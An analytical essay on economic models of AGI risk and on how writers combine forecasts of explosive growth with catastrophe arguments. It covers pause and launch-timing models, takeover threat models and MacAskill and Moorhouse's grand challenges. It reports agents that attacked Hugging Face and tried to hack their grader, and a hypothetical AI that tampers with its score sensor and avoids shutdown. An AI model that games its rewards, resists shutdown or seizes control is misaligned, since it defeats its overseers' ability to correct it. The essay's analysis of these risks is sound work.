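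Houlden then lets the planner choose how long to pause, assuming that the risk falls by roughly 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. At the slower rate, a five-year pause reduces the yearly risk from 1% to about 0.6%, and a 13-year pause reduces it to 0.27%. In the original results, a pause was worthwhile only if the risk fell quickly and the planner either valued extra wealth highly or discounted the future very little. In August 2025 Houlden announced an error in the code, which had been finding local optima, choices that were better than similar ones but not necessarily the best overall. With the corrected code, a pause is optimal for some settings, so the original table is not good evidence against pausing.

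In a second paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI anyway and compares the danger with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of its output to fight a disease that killed about 0.3% of the people it infected or threatened. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per person.

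In Jones's main example, there is a 1% chance of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones calculates that the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year, or 8.3% if the initial risk is half as large. He then varies the assumptions at random, with initial risks between 0% and 2%. On average the best amount is above 8% of GDP, and in most cases it is at least 1%. Spending nothing is best only when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. These calculations give no weight to future generations.

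Jones seems to undercount the cost in the March 2025 draft. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to almost 1.6 years of GDP, but he values removing all the removable risk at only 0.6 years of GDP. If the calculation counts all ten years of spending, the first dollar in the main example returns about 42 cents, so the best amount to spend is nothing. With a 5% risk, the corrected calculation supports spending about 8% of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. In the published chapter, he still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most cases. That conclusion is easier to defend if the risk is several per cent, or if future generations are counted, than with the figures in his main example.

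### The best time to launch AGI

Jones found that longer lives could justify far more risk than higher consumption could. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes this idea much further by considering only the interests of people alive now. He compares AGI to a dangerous operation for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

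Bostrom supposes that people have an average of 40 years left. If AGI cured ageing, everyone might have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching AGI with a chance x of killing everyone then lengthens the average life if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below 97%. If AGI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Both figures assume a choice between launching now and never launching. In practice, people could also wait while researchers made AGI safer, though some people would die during the wait.

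Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before AGI (1 in 40), m₁ the rate afterwards (1 in 1,400) and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk from AGI. In Bostrom's model, it is best to launch when that risk falls to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

If safety work cuts the risk of catastrophe by 10% a year, the break-even risk is 18.6%. At that level, waiting another year would lower the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during the year, and about four fifths of them would have survived the launch, so the deaths cancel the gain.

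The answer changes completely for somebody who cares only about whether humanity survives. Bostrom leaves this case for later work, but the same formula can give a rough idea if we assume that a successful AGI would end all non-AI threats to humanity's survival. The answer then depends on the chance that one of those threats destroys humanity during the wait, which an earlier example put at 0.1% a year.

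| Yearly fall in the risk from AGI | Launch for people alive today | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Launch for humanity's survival | Wait if the risk starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | at 69% | none | at 9% | 79 years |
| 10% | at 19% | 8 months | at 0.9% | 29 years |
| 50% | at 3.4% | 2.6 years | at 0.14% | 7 years |
| 90% | at 1.0% | 1.3 years | at 0.04% | 2.7 years |

In the second row, two people who agree on every fact could disagree by 28 years about the launch date. An individual's yearly chance of dying is 25 times the assumed chance of extinction, which gives people alive today a much stronger reason to hurry.

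Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, had already found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk than would be best for humanity. He was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble even for humanity as a whole. The table shows a similar result when safety work is slow. He also concluded that sharing safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk, because selfish actors could respond by launching sooner.

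Discounting makes the people in Bostrom's model more cautious, because most of the benefit would come centuries from now while the danger is immediate. If they give each year of their lives 3% less weight than the year before, the highest risk at which launching AGI now is better than never launching it falls from 97% to 44%. If life after AGI would be much better as well as longer, discounting can have the opposite effect, since impatient people want the better life to start soon.

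Bostrom also considers when a delay would help most. Before AGI exists, safety researchers must guess what it will be like. Once developers have a system ready to use, researchers can study it directly and use its abilities in their work. He expects safety to improve very quickly for some weeks or months, then more slowly as researchers solve the easier problems. In many of his scenarios the best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop the system quickly and then wait a few months or years before using it widely.

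A company with a clear lead could make such a pause on its own, although Bostrom notes that leads are now only a few months. Governments could enforce a longer pause, but he lists many ways it could go wrong. The ban might exempt military projects, drive research into secret programmes or never be lifted. Algorithms and chips might also keep improving during the pause, so that AI would advance dangerously fast once it ended.

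In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and that he chose to examine one moral perspective at a time.

Several readers in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* think the paper's focus on existing people decides the answer in advance. Existing people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Many want their children to outlive them, and many want humanity to continue. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations, so a focus on existing people is closer to how societies decide. That may be true, but giving future generations even a little weight could matter when the whole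 future could be lost.

The paper's way of adding up years is another weakness. Bostrom notes in passing that the risk could stand for the share of people who die instead of the chance that everyone does. The first calculation would then justify killing 97 of every 100 people so that the other three could live 1,400 years each, because their total of 4,200 years is more than the 4,000 that all hundred would otherwise have had. Most people would call that mass murder, but both this calculation and Jones's model add up years of life regardless of who gets them or who agreed to the gamble. Another reader pointed out that extinction might not be the worst result, since whoever controlled the AI could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Including outcomes worse than death would lower the acceptable risk.

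Bostrom's case for hurrying also depends on people having no other way to live much longer. If people became confident that ordinary medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer AGI, since most people alive today could expect to live to see it. He agreed with readers that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make a longer wait worthwhile, but said this progress had been slow so far.

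## How writers have combined growth and catastrophe

Many writers think AGI could both bring very fast growth and cause a catastrophe, but they connect the two claims in different ways. Some use growth to show how much is at stake and treat the danger as a separate question. Others argue that AGI is dangerous with little mention of growth, or treat rapid progress as the source of the danger. A reader can tell which claim a writer relies on by supposing that one of them is false and checking how much of the case remains.

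### Good's "last invention"

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he expected such a machine to set off an intelligence explosion and to be the last invention people would need to make, provided they could control it.

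Good's machine is by definition a better designer than any person, but an intelligence explosion might not follow, because each improvement could be harder to find than the one before. His worry about control would apply even if progress slowed to a stop after the first machine, since people would still be living alongside something that outperformed them at every kind of thinking. The benefits he promised also depend on control, because a machine with other goals might never invent what people need.

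As Gizmodo notes, writers who quote the passage usually leave out the paper's opening sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good, writing during the Cold War, was making an early version of the argument that delay has its own dangers. He later changed his mind about this, though his argument that machines could improve themselves did not have to change. In a 1998 autobiographical note, he suspected that "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would stop people from preventing a takeover by machines.

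### Open Philanthropy's two steps

When Open Philanthropy chose which problems to fund, it asked how many people each one affected and how deeply. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, therefore began with size. He asked whether AI could rival the most significant developments in history, named the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and defined transformative AI by comparison with them. Because that definition leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed one. AI is transformative if it meets at least one of these conditions:

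- it could do everything human scientists do to develop a technology that causes a transition on that scale;
- it could do the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of total wages, at roughly the cost of employing people;
- it is itself the technology that drives such a transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

AI that met any of these conditions could be good or bad for people. Karnofsky left the dangers for a second post. In a later note, Open Philanthropy stressed that it meant a far larger change than people usually mean by "transformative technologies".

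Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, expected the effects of AI to be mostly good, as he thinks the effects of past economic and technological development have been. He also warned of misuse, in which terrorists or authoritarian rulers get hold of powerful technologies that AI has helped to develop, and of accidents, in which a very capable AI pursues a goal that its programmers specified badly.

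The risk of misuse depends much more on the growth argument than the risk of accidents does. Karnofsky thought misuse could do nearly limitless damage if AI sped up a powerful enough technology, so this risk shrinks if AI does not speed up technology much. An accident requires only a capable system with the wrong goal. Karnofsky gives the example of a program that learns Atari games by maximising its score. A much more capable system of the same kind might find that it could tamper with the sensor that reports the score and then avoid being switched off. This would formally solve the problem its programmers had set.

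Karnofsky's rough impression in 2016 was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely, but likely enough to matter given the stakes. He wrote that most of the cause's importance came from the possibility of transformative AI, so without it only smaller problems such as driverless cars and job losses would remain. If AI were transformative but safe, the change would be just as large, but a charity would have less reason to get involved. Companies already had plenty of incentive to develop the technology, but Karnofsky thought they neglected work on the risks.

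### Karnofsky's "most important century"

Five years later, in his series on Cold Takes, Karnofsky gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He focused on AI that could automate science and technology, which he calls PASTA (a process for automating scientific and technological advancement) and which would cause the explosive growth. He then offered two ways of thinking about how to make the transition go well, the "caution" and "competition" frames.

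In the caution frame, the main concern is how the transition happens. Karnofsky ranks four outcomes from worst to best:

1. Misaligned AI spreads through space in pursuit of its own goals.
2. Rival countries or groups race to multiply and expand, or go to war, using AIs or digital people (minds that run on computers and can copy themselves).
3. Countries negotiate limits in advance, for instance on how many digital people each may create and where in space they may live.
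4. The world puts off every irreversible step until people have had time to decide together what they want.

In the competition frame, the main concern is who makes the decisions when growth takes off. Someone with this view might try to speed up AI in less authoritarian countries or at companies whose leaders seem wise. Someone in the caution frame would see the same actions as starting a race.

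Karnofsky takes both frames seriously but worries that people will overrate competition. People get excited more easily about helping the good side win than about avoiding a disaster for everyone, and they tend to be too confident about which side is good. Speeding up a favoured company can also make its supporters rich. How much weight each frame deserves depends heavily on how hard it is to align AI, and experts disagree widely about that. In an informal survey sent to about 117 people who work on long-term AI risk, some respondents put the chance that alignment problems would drastically worsen the future below 5%, and others above 95%.

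If alignment turned out to be easy, the competition frame would be just as strong. If growth did not explode this century, the stakes would be much the same, though Karnofsky accepts that they would be less urgent for people alive today. Growth therefore matters mainly for timing. The long-term importance of AGI depends on his further claim that whoever is in charge after the transition will create civilisations that stay stable for billions of years. Without that stability, later generations could correct this century's mistakes. Karnofsky lists this lock-in as a weak point that he could have done more to defend.

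### Danger without growth

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom opens with the history of economic growth but tells readers that his case need not rely on extrapolating from it. He is interested in how quickly a single system could pull ahead of everyone else, which he describes with a simple relation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. People supply the effort at first, but once the system supplies most of it, each improvement increases the effort available for the next. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. The relation does not include economic output, and a system could double its abilities several times inside a company before the company sold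 anything. Bostrom had suggested in an earlier paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days.

A system with a large enough lead would have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could take control of the world. He also argues that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, so a superintelligence might not care about people. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Existential risks from artificial intelligence* points out that the machine does not have to be conscious or wish anyone harm to be dangerous.

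None of these steps requires the world economy to grow faster. A slow takeoff would weaken the argument more than slow growth would, because rivals would have time to keep up, so Hanson and Garfinkel concentrate on the premise that takeoff will be fast. Growth matters more in a later part of the book, where many AIs compete and none has a decisive lead. In that scenario, cheap machine labour makes the economy boom and pushes wages below what people need to live on.

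Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on growth even less in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anybody builds a superintelligence with techniques like today's, it will kill everyone. Developers train AI systems instead of designing them, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that rewarding a behaviour in training does not give a system the goal its developers intended. They compare this with human tastes. Natural selection favoured people who liked energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories. A superintelligence might similarly want things that only loosely resemble what its developers rewarded, and those things would probably not include a world full of healthy, happy people.

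They argue that humanity would die as a side effect of the AI's use of land, energy and materials. This is an old theme in their field. The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said the plausible danger came from competition for scarce resources, not from resentful robots. An AI that built factories for its own purposes would in a sense cause explosive growth, but only after people had lost control. Bottlenecks in the human economy would therefore not weaken the argument.

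Very little of the book's argument would hold if its claims about training were wrong. Carlsmith accepts many of the same premises but estimates a much lower risk. The disagreement is mainly over how likely developers are to align AI well enough, and no growth forecast could settle that.

### One cause, many problems

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that rapid progress driven by AI would cause a series of problems, which they call grand challenges, even if the AI did exactly what its owners wanted. They reject the view that either AI is misaligned and humanity loses control forever, or it is aligned and solves every other problem.

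In "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask readers to imagine that the technological and political changes of the century after 1925 had happened in ten years. The Second World War would have lasted about seven months and the Cuban Missile Crisis 31 hours. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier.

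Human brains, elections and court cases would not speed up nearly as much as research. If everything sped up equally, the same events would simply happen faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the uneven speed-up with living through the past century's inventions at the normal pace while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

The following table gives some of the challenges they expect.

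| Challenge | Example | What people would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| New weapons | Deadly insect-sized drones, one for every person on Earth, could fit in a large aircraft hangar | How to defend against attackers who can prepare cheaply and in secret |
| Concentrated power | Robot soldiers and police never refuse an order, so a dictator no longer needs human supporters | Who may command them |
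| Digital minds | Companies create vast numbers of AIs without knowing whether they are conscious | What rights to give them, when one vote for each copy would favour whichever AI copied itself fastest |
| Space | One country or company claims most of the resources of the solar system | How to share resources that could dwarf those of the Earth |

Economic growth would make some of these problems worse. A world economy a thousand times larger could build a thousand times as many nuclear warheads. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a nuclear winter is unlikely with today's arsenals but would be much more likely with far bigger ones. Authoritarian countries might also grow faster than democracies, because they can ignore environmental rules and force their citizens to save more.

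MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the yearly risk of a global catastrophe to rise significantly for many years, but they say they are not arguing that rapid progress would be worse overall. The two claims are compatible. If the yearly risk rose from 0.1% to 0.5% but a century of progress took only ten years, the total risk over that progress would fall from 9.5% to 4.9%. Whether the yearly risk would rise by a larger factor than the pace of progress is a separate question.

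MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for preparing for these challenges, rather than concentrating on building an aligned superintelligence and leaving the rest to it. They accept that it could solve some of the challenges, but others would arrive first. AI well short of superintelligence might help somebody design a disease or stage a coup. If the coup succeeded, any later superintelligence would work for whoever was in power.

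Some solutions are also possible only in advance. Suppose two countries each think they have an even chance of winning the race to AGI. Each might prefer a guaranteed half of the gains to a coin toss for all of them, so both would sign an agreement to share. Once one country had won, it would have no reason to sign, because it would be giving up half of its gains for nothing in return. MacAskill and Moorhouse include agreements to share power and reforms to slow-moving institutions in the work that has to come before the intelligence explosion. AI advisers might greatly improve decisions, but somebody would still have to understand the advice and get a parliament to act on it.

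These reasons apply more strongly to some challenges than to others. Rules against AI-assisted coups are of little use if they are adopted after the first coup, but lawyers could wait for better advice before deciding who should own distant stars, as long as nobody was about to claim them.

This way of combining the arguments depends on rapid progress. If progress stayed at its present pace, MacAskill and Moorhouse would still expect grand challenges, but people would have decades to learn from their mistakes. If alignment turned out to be easy, nearly all the challenges would remain, and loyal robot soldiers would be easier to build. In *What We Owe the Future*, by contrast, MacAskill argues that the lasting effects come mainly from one of these challenges, value lock-in.

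### Amodei: benefits worth protecting

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, starts from the benefits of AI. In his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), he predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He described 20% annual growth in developing countries as a dream scenario. He said he usually wrote about risks because he saw them as the main obstacle to this future.

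Amodei's 2026 essays concentrate on that obstacle. In his January essay "The Adolescence of Technology", quoted in SiliconANGLE (2026), he complained that public debate had swung from exaggerated talk of doom to a focus on opportunity, and warned that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry about slow institutions.

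By September, Amodei (2026) had changed his mind about pace, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on companies to slow down. He still expected AI to be able to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years and to speed up economic growth greatly, and he mentioned that his own father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its own research pace, so the acceleration there may have been smaller than his wording suggests.

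The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei emphasises that the agents also tried to hack into the program that graded them, which resembles the behaviour in Karnofsky's Atari example. He accepts that the attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet.

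Amodei proposes that companies give outside evaluators the same access employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment research before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei wants to build AI for its benefits, and his only reason to build it more slowly is its danger. If the benefits turned out to be small, he would still want to continue, but only because authoritarian states might otherwise build powerful AI first. That reason depends on AI giving its owners power, so it would hold even if the economy grew no faster.

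Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, argues that the odds of disaster depend on how carefully people build AI, and are not fixed like a roll of "grim cosmic dice". He concludes that people should ask how to build AI as well as whether to. This is a fair criticism of models such as Jones's, in which nobody can make the AI safer. But the trade-off remains, because some risk will be left after every precaution, and somebody has to decide whether it is low enough. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. Since the company earns its money from AI, outsiders have good reason to check that judgement, and by November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

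Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50 km/h. After reading about the 14-day wait, he decided that 85 km/h would have been more accurate, and he thinks the only safe choice is to stop the car.

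Häggström assumes, optimistically by his own account, that there would be six more generations of Claude models between the start of runaway self-improvement and a critical level of ability. Six 14-day waiting periods add up to 84 days, far less than the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. Amodei describes the waiting rule as a first small step and wants legislation to go further, so the comparison applies more to Anthropic's present commitment than to his whole plan. They disagree mainly about whether AI developers can learn to build superintelligence safely while they continue to advance towards it. Häggström could accept all of Amodei's predictions about medicine and growth and still want developers to stop.

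### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt both the growth argument and the catastrophe argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet. A normal technology, in their sense, can transform society, but over decades and with people remaining in control of it.

They expect slow change because inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them are separate processes. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for about forty years, until they redesigned their buildings and working practices. Adoption is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. One widely used program for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests, then missed two thirds of the cases when hospitals used it.

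Narayanan and Kapoor also question the idea of superintelligence. They doubt that intelligence is a single scale on which machines could far surpass people, and they think power, the ability to change the world, matters more. In their view, people have greatly increased their power by using tools, and AI is one more tool. They expect much of human work to become supervising AI systems, with the help of audits, monitoring and strict limits on what each system can access. They argue that if an AI misunderstood instructions as badly as the imaginary paperclip maker, it would fail at ordinary jobs long before anyone trusted it with power. They take accidents and misuse seriously but prefer to strengthen defences where attacks happen, for instance with better filters for fraudulent emails.

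Narayanan and Kapoor answer the growth argument with slow adoption and the catastrophe argument with human control. Either answer could be right without the other. If businesses adopted AI much faster than they expect, human control might still work, though people would have less time to set it up. If human control failed, slow adoption would offer little protection against an AI that did harm before it reached customers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test at the time, so the attack didn't depend on any business adopting them. The damage was limited, however, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI failures will resemble other serious but manageable accidents.

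In a joint article in late 2025, they and several of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, agreed, among other things, that AI will behave like a normal technology until developers build what they call strong AGI. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived and came into use in the near future. Their remaining disagreement is mainly about how soon such a system could exist and how quickly people would adopt it. So far, the survey in which most executives saw no effect from AI supports the expectation of slow adoption, but it is much weaker evidence about what developers will be able to build.

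### Counting the same future twice

Anyone who combines the two arguments has to avoid adding the value of growth to the value of preventing catastrophe. Suppose the best possible future is worth 100 points, and that without AGI humanity would stagnate and achieve only 40.

| Future | Expected value |
|---|---|
| No AGI | 40 |
| AGI with a 20% risk of losing everything | 80 |
| AGI with no risk | 100 |

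Building AGI adds 40 points, and removing the risk adds another 20, so the most anyone can gain is 60. Valuing AGI at 60 points for growth and safety work at 20 more for reducing risk counts 20 points twice, because the 60 points already include the gain from avoiding catastrophe.

Karnofsky avoided this mistake in 2016 by looking at the whole distance between the best and worst outcomes, which includes each point only once. A long list of challenges makes the mistake easier. If five independent problems each had a 10% chance of ruining the entire future, the chance that at least one would do so would be 41%, less than the sum of 50%. Solving one problem would raise the chance of a good future by only 6.6 percentage points, because any of the other four could still ruin it.

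The problems on MacAskill and Moorhouse's list also overlap. They point out that the same loyal robot armies could both put a dictator in power and keep the dictator's values in force. Adding the expected losses from concentrated power to those from value lock-in would therefore count some futures twice.

### Mistaking evidence of growth for evidence of danger

In the earlier example of correlated risks, news of explosive growth doubled the estimated chance of an existential catastrophe, but only because it revealed that developers had built very capable AI. Somebody who already knows how capable AI is should not raise the estimate again just because the economy is booming. Suppose such a person thinks there is a 20% chance that the AI is dangerous and, with invented numbers, considers two kinds of evidence:

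| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if AI is dangerous | Chance of seeing it if AI is safe | Updated chance that AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output grows by 30% a year | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| AI agents often break rules during tests | 50% | 20% | 38% |

The rule-breaking raises the estimated probability that the AI is dangerous, because a dangerous AI is more likely to break rules. The boom doesn't change that estimate, since it is equally likely whether or not the AI is dangerous.

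In his second 2016 post, Karnofsky wrote that a catastrophic accident makes sense only for certain kinds of transformative AI. An AI that transformed the economy by reading medical scans and designing batteries might never have goals of its own. Growth can still be evidence of danger if it helps cause it, as when a larger industrial base produces more warheads. In that case, a writer has to show that the extra output would go into weapons and that defences would not improve as fast.

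Amodei's two reasons for slowing down rest on different kinds of evidence. Faster progress increases the danger only if safety research does not keep up, and he believes it is falling behind. The attack on Hugging Face is direct evidence about how AI agents behave, but his warning about the entire internet also depends on a forecast of how capable such agents will be within a year.
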